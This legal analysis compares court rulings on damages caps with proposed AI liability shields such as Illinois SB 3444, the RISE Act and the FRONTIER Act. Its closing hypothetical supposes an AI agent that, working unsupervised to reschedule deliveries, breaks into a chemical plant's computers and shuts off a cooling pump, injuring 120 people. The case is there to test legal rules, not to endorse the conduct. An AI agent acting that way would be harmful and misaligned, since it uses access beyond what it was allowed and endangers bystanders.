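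In *Busch v. McInnis Waste Systems, Inc.* (2020), the company argued to the Oregon Supreme Court that full economic damages plus $500,000 is always a substantial remedy. It relied on *Greist v. Phillips* (1995), in which the court had upheld the same $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages in a wrongful death suit. Chief Justice Walters answered that *Greist* had also depended on the nature of the claim, since wrongful death is a statutory claim and Oregon had limited recovery for it during 113 of the previous 133 years. Busch had an ordinary negligence claim, which the common law had never capped.

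Walters then applied the test from *Horton*, which weighs a law's departure from the common law against the legislature's reasons for it. The legislature had wanted to lower insurance costs, which might help the public, but people like Busch got nothing in return for what they lost. The legislature also had not tried to set the cap high enough to fully compensate most victims. It set the cap in 1987 and never adjusted it, although by 2020 a cap with the same buying power would have been about $1.16 million.

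The share of the verdict left after the cap mattered little to the outcome. The child in *Horton* lost the constitutional challenge and kept about 25 percent of the verdict, while Busch won his challenge to a cap that would have left him about 26 percent. Walters wrote that comparing the verdict with the capped amount is only a final check, after the court has examined the legislature's reasons.

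*Busch* left part of the cap in place. The *Oregon Revised Statutes* now describe it as a limit on wrongful death claims, which is roughly where *Greist* had left it in force. In *Fisher v. Lee*, decided on July 1, 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals found that even this narrower cap can go too far.

Grant Fisher, 23, was driving on Highway 26 in 2021 when a man under the influence of narcotics rear-ended his truck at about 96 miles per hour. The truck hit a tree and caught fire. Fisher remained conscious for about eight minutes, according to DeShaw Law's *What a Wrongful Death Attorney Wants You to Know* (2026). He left a wife and a four-month-old daughter. The trial court set the noneconomic damages at $20 million, then reduced them to $500,000.

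The appeals court accepted that the legislature may generally limit a claim it created, and it rejected an equal-treatment argument. But the reduced award failed the final check. Judge Powers wrote that the goal of cheaper insurance "cannot bear the weight of the dramatic reduction" in this case, especially when nearly 40 years of inflation had eroded the $500,000.

*Fisher* is weaker authority than the size of the award suggests. Nanguneri (2026), in *Oregon Court of Appeals sides with fatal car crash victim*, reports that the driver, who is in prison, did not appear and had no lawyer to oppose the suit. Nobody on his side defended the cap. The ruling is also limited to its own facts and leaves open how small a fraction is too small. Oregon's cap now works for moderate losses but may fail for the worst ones, which insurers most wanted to limit.

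### Equal protection: who bears the cost of the cap?

A damages cap reduces compensation only for the most severely injured victims, whose losses exceed it. Most equal protection challenges to caps are based on this unequal burden.

Michelle McCall died of blood loss after giving birth under the care of Air Force medical staff. A federal judge put the noneconomic losses of her son and parents at $2 million, but Florida law capped the total at $1 million regardless of the number of survivors. In *Estate of McCall v. United States* (2014), the Florida Supreme Court held that the cap violated the state constitution's equal protection guarantee, because each survivor's share shrank as the number of survivors grew. The lead opinion also concluded that the evidence for the malpractice insurance crisis cited by the legislature was unconvincing. In *North Broward Hospital District v. Kalitan* (2017),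 the court voted 4 to 3 to extend the ruling to patients who survive their injuries.

Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a cap the next year on harsher facts. Ascaris Mayo lost all four limbs after doctors failed to diagnose an infection in time. A jury awarded her and her husband $16.5 million in noneconomic damages, but the cap was $750,000. In *Mayo v. Wisconsin Injured Patients and Families Compensation Fund* (2018), the court held 5–2 that the legislature could rationally expect a cap to help keep health care affordable and available. Patients could still recover all their economic losses, from a state-run fund if necessary.

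The Florida and Wisconsin courts both said they were applying rational-basis review, but the Florida court checked whether the legislature's account of the insurance market was true, while the Wisconsin court asked only whether it was plausible. A challenger therefore needs to know how a state's judges apply the test as well as which test they have adopted. Florida's version is fairer to victims, but it requires judges to settle disputes about insurance economics, where experts disagree and conditions change after the ruling.

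### Ohio's cap, one patient at a time

Ohio courts have mostly asked whether the cap is fair to the particular plaintiff. In 1991 the state's supreme court struck down a $200,000 malpractice cap because it found no evidence that the cap would lower the cost of care. In 2007 it upheld a new cap on general injury claims that exempted catastrophic injuries, and in 2016 it applied that cap to a victim of child sexual abuse. In a similar case in December 2022, the court held the cap invalid as applied to Amanda Brandt, after a trial judge had cut $20 million from her award, according to Legal Newsline's *Ohio Supreme Court eliminates damages cap for sexual abuse victim*.

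Malpractice claims have their own cap, which rises to $500,000 for catastrophic injuries but does not exempt them. John Paganini, who was 92, lost an eye to an infection after cataract surgery in 2021. He had no lost income to claim, so he asked only for noneconomic damages, and the jury awarded him $1,487,500. A cap on noneconomic damages can be especially limiting for retired people, whose awards may consist almost entirely of those damages, because they have no lost salary to recover in full.

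The trial judge refused to apply the cap, and the Ohio Court of Appeals (2025) agreed that it was unconstitutional as applied to Paganini. Court News Ohio's *Are Caps on Damages for Catastrophic Injuries Unconstitutional?* (2026) describes the evidence the court relied on. A state commission reported in 2019 that fewer than 1 percent of malpractice cases ended in a verdict for the patient. Jury awards had exceeded the caps in only 30 cases since 2005, too few to have much effect on premiums. The doctor argued that the legislature had studied the problem when it acted in 2003 and needed only a rational reason for the cap.

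Two other appeals panels ruled in 2025, one of them in *Lyon v. Riverside Methodist Hospital*. Doctors had failed to diagnose a patient's vitamin deficiency in time, and she suffered severe brain damage. The jury awarded over $5 million for medical expenses and $20 million in noneconomic damages (Kaeser and La Fayette, 2025, *Ohio appellate decision places statutory cap on non-economic damages*). The court refused to apply the cap on noneconomic damages to her, partly on equal protection grounds. It reasoned that she would have kept the full award if the same defendants had injured her in a car accident.

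In *McNalley v. Keiser* (2025), another panel of the Ohio Court of Appeals ordered the trial judge to apply the cap. JD Supra's *Ohio Appellate Courts Split on Constitutionality of Medical Malpractice Damages Cap* explains that the parties had offered so few facts about the patient that the panel treated the case as a facial challenge, which is much harder to win. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to. A patient's lawyer challenging the cap in Ohio has to build a factual record about the injury and what the cap achieves.

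The Ohio Supreme Court heard Paganini's case on February 10, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its decision will probably determine whether the reasoning in *Lyon* survives.

### Does a cap take over the judge's work?

Under a long-standing power called remittitur, a judge who finds a jury's award clearly excessive can offer the plaintiff a choice between a lower amount and a new trial. In *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), a suit by a worker badly burned in a forklift accident, the Illinois Supreme Court called a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages a "legislative remittitur". The court held that the cap intruded on the judicial branch because it reduced awards automatically, without a judge examining the evidence or giving the plaintiff a choice. It used the same reasoning in *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010) to strike down a cap that covered only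 malpractice.

Nebraska's supreme court rejected the argument in *Gourley v. Nebraska Methodist Health System* (2003). Colin Gourley was born with severe brain damage, and the jury awarded $5,625,000. State law limited all of his damages, including those for medical care, to $1.25 million. The court upheld the limit because legislatures may change the common law, including by setting a general limit on damages.

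Nebraska's argument is stronger. A legislature that enacts a cap makes a rule for future cases, whereas a judge who orders a remittitur decides that a particular jury misjudged the evidence. If setting damages in advance were a judicial function, it would be hard to defend statutes that double or triple damages, which courts apply routinely.

The cap struck down in *Lebron* was part of a larger law that also covered insurance regulation and the discipline of doctors. The legislature had written that the law's parts were not severable, so the ruling invalidated the whole law.

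### Special legislation and shields for one industry

Nineteenth-century legislatures spent much of their time passing private laws for particular companies, towns and people. Many states responded by amending their constitutions to prohibit special laws. Illinois's current clause forbids a "special or local law" wherever a general one "is or can be made applicable."

*Best* rested on this clause too. The cap covered death, bodily injury and property damage, but not harms such as defamation, and it denied full compensation only to people with severe injuries. The court found no connection between those distinctions and the legislature's aim of making damages more consistent. Oklahoma's supreme court used a similar clause in *Beason v. I.E. Miller Services* (2019). The state constitution forbids limits on damages for wrongful death, so the legislature capped only the claims of people who survived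 their injuries. The court held that the legislature could not single them out.

These clauses matter even more for a shield that protects one industry, because the statute favors that industry on its face. The leading Illinois example is *Skinner v. Anderson* (1967). The legislature had set a deadline for suing architects and building contractors over defective construction. The Illinois Supreme Court struck the law down because owners and suppliers of materials might be equally to blame for the same accident but got no protection. The court focused on the defendants the legislature had left out, whereas in a remedy clause challenge courts focus on what the victim lost.

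A legislature can often fix this defect by rewording the law. Illinois passed a new deadline that protected anyone who designed, planned, supervised or managed construction. It covered much the same people as before, but the court upheld it in 1986 because it depended on the work a defendant did, not the defendant's profession. In many states, the test for special legislation is also now close to ordinary rational-basis review, and courts usually accept that malpractice insurance has problems of its own. Nebraska's court rejected a special legislation argument in *Gourley* for a similar reason.

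A state constitution's special legislation clause is most useful against a law that protects one kind of company while leaving others liable for the same activity, or that sets a threshold only a few companies meet. A challenger can ask why a general law would not have worked, and the state needs a reason connected with the danger or the insurance market. The industry's request for protection is not enough. None of this applies to a federal shield, because the US Constitution has no special legislation clause.

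### After a defeat

Legislatures seldom accept these rulings as final. The most direct response is to amend the constitution, as Texas did after *Lucas*. Texas voters approved the amendment in September 2003 by about 51 percent to 49. The amendment authorized caps on noneconomic damages in medical cases immediately and, from 2005, in other cases if three-fifths of the members of each house agree. With that majority, the Texas legislature could cap noneconomic damages in suits against almost any industry without violating the state's remedy clause.

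Missouri's legislature restored a cap on malpractice damages without a popular vote after the state supreme court struck one down in 2012. The court had held that the cap violated the jury clause, overruling its own 1992 decision. The clause protected claims that juries decided when the state adopted its constitution, including malpractice. In 2015 the legislature replaced the common-law malpractice claim with a statutory one that included a cap. Maria Ordinola then won $1 million in noneconomic damages, which the trial judge reduced to about $749,000. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the reduction in 2021 because her claim was now statutory, so the old jury right did not apply to it.

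Replacing the old claim with a new one looks like a formality, since patients still sued the same doctors over the same mistakes. It follows the logic of *Wren*, in which Wisconsin's court held that a claim the legislature has abolished carries no jury right. But it works only if the legislature may abolish the claim. In Arizona, doing so would violate the anti-abrogation clause, and in Florida the legislature would have to show that the new claim was a reasonable alternative to the old one.

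New justices can also lead a court to overrule its precedent. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down an earlier malpractice cap in 2005, and the legislature enacted the $750,000 limit the following year. Justice Roggensack, who had dissented in 2005, wrote the 2018 opinion in *Mayo* that overruled the earlier decision. *Kalitan* may be vulnerable too, because three of the four justices in its majority retired in January 2019. Georgia's court also had new members when it decided *Clark*, but it treated that as a reason to keep its precedent.

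### What a count of rulings can show

Lawyers on both sides often cite the number of states that have upheld or struck down caps. Perkins Coie, a law firm, wrote after two Oregon decisions in 2017 that Oregon had joined six other states whose courts had ruled caps unconstitutional. That count leaves out the states whose courts have upheld caps. It also included Oregon based on an intermediate court's rulings, and two years later the state's supreme court decided one of those two cases on statutory grounds, without deciding whether the cap was constitutional.

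The larger problem is that many states have been on both sides.

| State | Rulings of the highest court on caps |
|---|---|
| Florida | Struck down 1987; upheld 1993, when tied to an offer of arbitration; struck down 2014 and 2017 |
| Kansas | Upheld 2012; struck down 2019 |
| Missouri | Upheld 1992; struck down 2012; upheld 2021 |
| Ohio | Struck down 1991; upheld 2007 and 2016; invalid for one victim 2022 |
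| Oregon | Upheld for wrongful death 1995; struck down 1999 and 2020 |
| Wisconsin | Struck down 2005; upheld 2018 |

Missouri and Wisconsin would each have been classified differently in a 2011 tally of cap rulings than in a 2019 one. Tallies also combine rulings under different clauses, rulings on different kinds of cap, and rulings that protect only one plaintiff. They can show that a cap, unlike a federal shield, has a real chance of being struck down, but not how likely that is for a new law in a particular state.

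In *University of Miami v. Echarte* (1993), the Florida Supreme Court upheld a law that limited patients' noneconomic damages when a defendant offered to arbitrate. In arbitration, the defendant had to accept responsibility for paying the patient's losses, and the court reasoned that patients gained a quicker and more certain recovery in return for the limit. In 1987, the court had struck down a general damages cap that gave victims no comparable benefit.

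### Caps and full bars are open to different attacks

A full bar on claims takes more from victims than a damages cap does, yet it is less likely to be struck down under some constitutional clauses. The clearest example is the right to a jury trial. Courts in Georgia and Kansas objected that a cap lets the jury value a claim and then discards part of its award. If the legislature abolishes the claim, the jury has nothing to decide, at least on the reasoning in *Wren*. The separation of powers argument also disappears, since a judge has no award to reduce. Georgia courts might not accept the jury point, because the court in *Nestlehutt* accepted that the legislature can change the common law but denied that it can remove constitutional rights attached to common-law claims.

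Under a remedy clause, by contrast, a victim whose claim is barred entirely usually has a stronger case than one whose damages are capped. Most courts will let a legislature reduce a remedy that they would not let it abolish. Oregon's court examines partial reductions unusually closely, but even it allowed one in *Horton*. To justify a full bar, the state must point to a substitute remedy or, in some states, a very strong public need.

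Equal protection and special legislation arguments depend more on which groups a law treats differently than on the kind of shield it provides. A general damages cap separates victims by how badly they are hurt. A full bar on suits against one industry treats all of that industry's victims alike but leaves them worse off than people injured in the same way by another business. A damages cap for one industry makes both distinctions, and a challenger can attack either.

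A shield that requires proof of gross negligence falls between the two. The jury still decides the case and the judge doesn't reduce its award to fit a cap, so the arguments that defeated Georgia's cap are weak against this kind of shield. Courts that reason as Arizona's did in *Roebuck* could still strike it down under their state's remedy clause.

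## What the AI bills would shield

Legislators began proposing liability shields for AI developers in 2025, but none of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. Some would bar injury claims directly. Others would override state AI laws, and a few words in each of those bills determine whether it would also end an injured person's negligence suit. News reports do not always distinguish between the two kinds of bill.

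### Illinois SB 3444

The broadest shield is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill usually called SB 3444. Under its main provision, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it published two safety documents.

The shield protects companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that the model caused or "materially enabled." The harm must come from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

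The shield would apply if a terrorist made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or if an AI agent, acting on its own, shut down hospital computers and killed 100 patients. It probably would not apply if a hacker directed the same attack step by step, because a person intervened and malware is not on the list of weapons.

Below the threshold, ordinary law applies. Victims could sue the developer for negligence if an accident injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. In some cases the company would therefore have a reason to argue that its model had hurt more people. The thresholds that SB 3444 uses to bar victims' claims are similar to those that safety statutes use to identify the disasters developers must plan for.

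The bill would eliminate negligence and strict product liability claims over critical harms. It does not specify whether the victim must prove recklessness or the developer must disprove it. It also does not limit the protection to private lawsuits, so a company could try to invoke it against a state attorney general's suit.

### What a developer would have to do

To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol must summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it uses, whether outsiders check its work, how it prevents theft of unreleased models, how it monitors deployed models, and when it reassesses them. The transparency report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about them.

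These conditions set no minimum standard for the safety work. A company could meet them by promising very little testing and doing that much. The duty to follow the protocol also covers only the period before release. A company that promised to monitor its model and then stopped would apparently stay protected, unless stopping was reckless. A company can also skip both documents for a model that it does not reasonably expect to differ materially from one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

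A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns codes of practice for general-purpose models. It can also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models and release information about the evaluations of public ones. The models do not have to do well in the evaluations. The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's substantially similar safety law.

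That last provision weakens the argument that SB 3444 would encourage disclosure. California and New York already require large developers to publish much of this information, so the main companies could qualify for the shield by doing what they must do anyway.

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information", without giving reasons. A company that publishes nothing goes without the shield but faces no penalty, because the bill has none. A developer with a federal agreement must file a certificate with the state attorney general, and the bill prohibits false statements in it but sets no punishment for them.

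Victims would get nothing in exchange, since the bill creates no compensation fund and does not require developers to carry insurance. The whole Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. A federal law that only required disclosure might therefore end the shield, and the bill has no rule for people injured before then.

The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On July 6 the governor signed a different bill, SB 315. It made Illinois the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large developers and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 3444 will lapse if it does not pass before the current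 General Assembly ends in January 2027.

### The dispute over SB 3444

OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a change of approach for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped state laws would shape a national framework.

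The bill would leave reckless developers liable and would not cover smaller disasters. Anthropic, a competitor that opposed it, overstated this protection by calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The law professor Gabriel Weil described the bill more accurately when he told Munis that developers would get "near total protection from liability" for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement.

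Anat Lior, another law professor, objected to the fault standard. She said that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, and that proving a developer intentionally caused such a harm would be very hard. Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to activities such as blasting, and it is unsettled whether it would apply to training an AI model. Even if it does not, the bill would be a large concession compared with ordinary negligence.

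The fault standard could also discourage testing, because a company that never looked for a danger cannot consciously disregard it. The protocol offsets this only to the extent that it commits the company to testing.

A better argument for a shield at this scale than the one OpenAI gave is that the damages from an engineered pandemic could exceed everything a developer owns, so liability beyond that point may add little deterrence, and insurers may refuse to cover the risk. Congress had similar concerns about nuclear power, but the Price-Anderson Act still left victims a large fund. SB 3444 would instead remove liability for negligence from the first dollar. Capping liability at an amount developers could insure would address the same concerns at much less cost to victims.

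### The RISE Act

A narrower federal proposal, the *RISE Act of 2025*, covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use when serving clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025 as S. 2081. A developer that met its conditions would be immune from civil liability for the tool's errors, unless it acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct.

The definition of "error" includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. A careless developer would ordinarily be liable for such errors, so the bill removes the core of a negligence claim. The definition of "developer" is also broad and includes a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

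The RISE Act requires considerably more disclosure than SB 3444. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card that describes the product's training data, evaluations, performance and limitations at least as rigorously as industry peers do. It must also publish the model specification, including hidden instructions given to the model, any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer must give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

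The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the failure to update causes a later injury. If a company learns that its diagnostic tool misreads scans from one brand of machine, and the tool harms a patient two weeks later, the company has not yet missed the deadline. The patient would have to argue that the company was reckless to keep supplying the tool without a warning.

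Lummis's bill would displace state claims covered by the immunity, except those based on "fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside the scope of professional use". A person who gets bad medical advice directly from a chatbot could still sue, because no professional was involved.

The RISE Act's findings emphasize that professionals have a duty to understand their tools. Under a similar rule in prescription drug law, manufacturers usually warn doctors, who then advise patients. But a drug manufacturer that gives doctors an inadequate warning can be liable for negligence, while an AI developer often could not be under the bill.

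The patient could still sue the doctor, but that helps only if the doctor was negligent. If the doctor reasonably relied on a tool with a defect the developer should have found but missed, the patient might have nobody to sue. A developer cannot document a defect it has missed, so although supporters could argue that better documentation would make such cases rarer, it would help only with known defects.

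The bill's planned effective date, December 1, 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

Congress has also considered bills that would displace state AI laws without expressly protecting developers from injury suits. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Later proposals were narrower and paired preemption with federal safety duties.

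On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors. For three years, it would also preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

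Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill dated July 22, takes up the safety part of that draft. It would bar states from imposing new disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting obligations on developers where these relate to catastrophic risks. The preemption section has no expiry date. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

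Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would create a "duty of care" for developers of the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would override state AI laws, but that its text was still unpublished on September 14. A separate omnibus bill would supersede state law that conflicts with some of its provisions, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

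The table shows how each proposal treats state tort claims.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | Wording on tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Does not preempt "common law remedies", according to its sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act | "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Spares "generally applicable laws" that "do not target artificial intelligence developers"; does not mention common law |
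| Senate duty-of-care draft | State AI laws | No published text |
| Senate omnibus bill | State law that conflicts with certain provisions | Spares "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" |

### Would tort claims survive?

The express preemption clause in the draft Great American AI Act would leave product liability and other common-law claims in place. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, states this explicitly, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) warned companies not to expect the draft to remove those claims.

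Other accounts omitted this exemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentioned only the exemption for laws on the use or deployment of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary and Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) also left it out. A document from the office of Trahan, one of the sponsors, added to the confusion by describing the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them.

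The draft's wording supports the exemption. It would forbid states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a "law or regulation" on AI development. In *Sprietsma*, the Supreme Court interpreted nearly the same phrase as not covering common-law claims.

State statutes that impose liability specifically on AI developers would be more vulnerable to preemption. Bullock expects courts to ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating development, which the draft defines to include training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. If a legislature made developers strictly liable for inadequate testing, a company could argue that the law was preempted, and the state could reply that the law governs harm after deployment. The same liability would be less likely to be preempted if a state court recognized it under common law. The federal gun shield does the opposite,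 because its predicate exception lets legislatures create liability that courts cannot.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It does not mention common law, and its ban covers any state "requirement", a word the Supreme Court usually reads to include tort duties. But negligence law is generally applicable and does not target AI developers, and an established duty of reasonable care is arguably not a "new" obligation. The ban is also limited to disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. A claim that a developer released a model without adequate safeguards would probably survive. A claim that a developer failed to warn the public about a catastrophic risk, or should have hired an outside evaluator, comes much closer to those subjects, and the developer would cite *Durnell*.

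Obernolte and his colleagues could remove most of this doubt by restoring the phrase "common law remedies". If they leave it out, companies could argue that Congress considered the exemption and rejected it.

The Senate's term "duty of care" could also mislead. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes it as a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, which differs from the duty in a negligence claim. Victims might gain no new claim, and they could lose existing ones if the final text broadly preempted state law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by late September.

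### Immunity for the auditors

The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a strong liability shield. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures at least every six months. If a catastrophe followed, the organization would be immune from nearly all claims for loss that the catastrophe caused, and even for loss merely "relating to" it.

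Congress used the same broad phrase in the PREP Act, the shield for pandemic medical products, and the FRONTIER Act also borrows that law's definition of willful misconduct. An auditor would be liable only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, proven by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an auditor that followed the bill's requirements and the government's rules could not have committed willful misconduct. Owners of damaged property would have no claim against the auditor. The draft Great American AI Act would also make auditors immune.

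The best argument for this immunity is that few firms would audit for a modest fee if they could be held liable for a disaster. But developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be undemanding. Bullock, writing about the Illinois audit law, expects that only the "uncertain prospect" of tort liability would eventually discourage developers from hiring auditors who approve everything. He thinks federal licensing and conflict-of-interest rules could do better. The FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke an auditor's license. Victims could still sue the developer, but the immunity would leave them relying on regulators to discipline auditors.

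Other proposals would have given certification a larger role. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defense against injury suits if a state-approved private body had certified their models. Early versions of a 2026 Virginia bill would have set up licensing for independent verifiers, but the legislature enacted only a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

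### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines and that federal rules must be able to survive changes of government. Bullock adds that only the federal government has the expertise and money to regulate something this complex. He doubts, for example, that Illinois can supervise technical audits of companies based in other states.

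Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Bullock shares this worry because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, and Congress might lock in the rules of 2026 while the technology becomes more dangerous. He calls the draft the best federal framework so far but would not pass it without narrower preemption.

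None of this is a strong argument for displacing tort claims. A developer can publish one safety framework nationwide and still face negligence suits in fifty states, as car manufacturers do under federal safety standards. Tort law creates some of the same inconsistency, because juries in different states may disagree about what precautions were reasonable. But a company can usually decide for itself how to respond to a verdict, which it can't do when state rules conflict on the format of an audit.

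Some supporters of preemption have made the same distinction. The policy writer Dean Ball (2025) drafted a statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that would pause state AI rules for three years and "clarify and reinforce the common law" to hold developers accountable.

### Bills that would widen liability

Other legislators want to make it easier to sue AI companies. An Illinois bill that Anthropic supported, SB 3261, would make developers liable if a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Munis also reports that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In Congress, the Senate omnibus bill would repeal Section 230, which shields online services.

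In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill meant to help people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate plan on catastrophic risks the same day.

A preemption clause like the one in the Great American AI Act draft might override the state proposals. A federal liability law could avoid this weakness because such a clause would not affect a claim that Congress had created. Any federal bill, whether it would shield developers or expose them to more suits, will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

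## Putting an AI safe harbor through the tests

No court has ruled on a liability shield for AI developers. One way to predict what a court would do is to apply the rulings on other industries to a single hypothetical accident.

Suppose a logistics company leaves an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to reschedule deliveries overnight. To get data it needs, the agent breaks into a chemical plant's computers and accidentally shuts down a cooling pump. Gas escapes and seriously injures 120 people. No person directed the break-in, which would have been a crime if a person had done it. The model's developer had tested how much it knew about chemistry, but not how it behaves when it works alone for hours and runs into a locked system. A careful developer would have tested both. Nobody at the developer recognized the danger, so the developer was careless but not reckless.

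Each victim loses $4 million, made up of $1.5 million in medical bills and lost wages and $2.5 million in noneconomic damages.

### What the victims would recover

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer would owe $480 million if a court held it responsible for the whole loss. With a $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages, each victim would receive $2 million. Under Illinois's SB 3444, the victims would get nothing from the developer if it had met the bill's conditions.

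| Rule | Each of 120 victims | All 120 victims | If only 99 people were hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $4 million | $480 million | $396 million |
| $500,000 cap on noneconomic damages | $2 million | $240 million | $198 million |
| SB 3444, conditions met | Nothing | Nothing | $396 million |

Under SB 3444, the hundredth serious injury would reduce the developer's liability from $396 million to zero. The bill does not define "serious injury" or specify when to count the victims. If 97 people went to the hospital that night and five more developed lung disease a year later, the developer could ask a court to dismiss lawsuits that were already well advanced. The bill also doesn't specify whether victims who had already settled could keep their money.

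The parties would also argue about human involvement, but on unexpected sides. A developer would normally try to blame the logistics company for leaving the agent unsupervised and ignoring its alerts. But SB 3444 covers an accident like this only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", so a developer that put too much of the blame on its customer would lose the shield, and the victims would want to prove that someone had intervened.

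As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaced negligence claims of this kind. So if SB 3444 became law and covered the accident, the victims would have to challenge the shield itself.

### Illinois: the remedy clause

Illinois courts have given little force to the state constitution's remedy clause, although it sounds stronger than most. It guarantees everyone "a certain remedy in the laws for all injuries and wrongs", but in *Sullivan v. Midlothian Park* (1972) the state supreme court called it "an expression of a philosophy and not a mandate" to provide a remedy in any specific form.

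The ruling most useful to a developer is *Bilyk v. Chicago Transit Authority* (1988). Bilyk told a bus driver that several apparently drunk passengers were threatening him. According to his complaint, the driver did nothing and the passengers beat him severely. A statute made the transit authority immune from suits for failing to prevent crimes by passengers, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld it because Bilyk could still sue his attackers. The court had used the same reasoning in 1984 to uphold immunity for landowners when snowmobilers were injured on their land, because the snowmobilers could still sue the manufacturer or other drivers. It also said the remedy clause allows the legislature to raise the standard for liability from ordinary negligence to "wilful and wanton" negligence, which is close to recklessness.

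SB 3444 fits both lines of reasoning because it leaves developers liable for recklessness and does not protect the logistics company or the plant's operator. The victims' best precedent is *Heck v. Schupp* (1946), in which the court struck down a ban on suits for breach of promise to marry and alienation of affections because it left injured people with no remedy. But that law abolished the claims entirely, while SB 3444 still allows suits for recklessness.

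The law professor Parness, in *Survey of Illinois Law* (2014), reads the precedents more narrowly. He focuses on *Clarke v. Storchak*, a 1940s decision that upheld a ban on negligence suits by passengers who rode for free. The court accepted the legislature's view that drivers who feared lawsuits would stop offering lifts, so passengers as a group gained something from the ban. A pedestrian hit by the same driver would gain nothing from it, and Parness doubts that the legislature could take away the pedestrian's claim. The people living near the chemical plant resemble the pedestrian, since many of them may never have used the model.

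The later decisions do not adopt this distinction. In *Bilyk*, the court described the legislature's power to raise the fault standard without any such limit, and the law in that case could leave a victim with no one worth suing. The remedy clause alone probably would not defeat SB 3444.

### Illinois: the jury right

Illinois protects the right to a jury "as heretofore enjoyed". In *Kakos v. Butler* (2016), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down a law that reduced civil juries from twelve people to six. In *Cotton v. Coccaro* (2023), the Illinois Appellate Court added that the right covers negligence claims and includes having the jury decide the damages.

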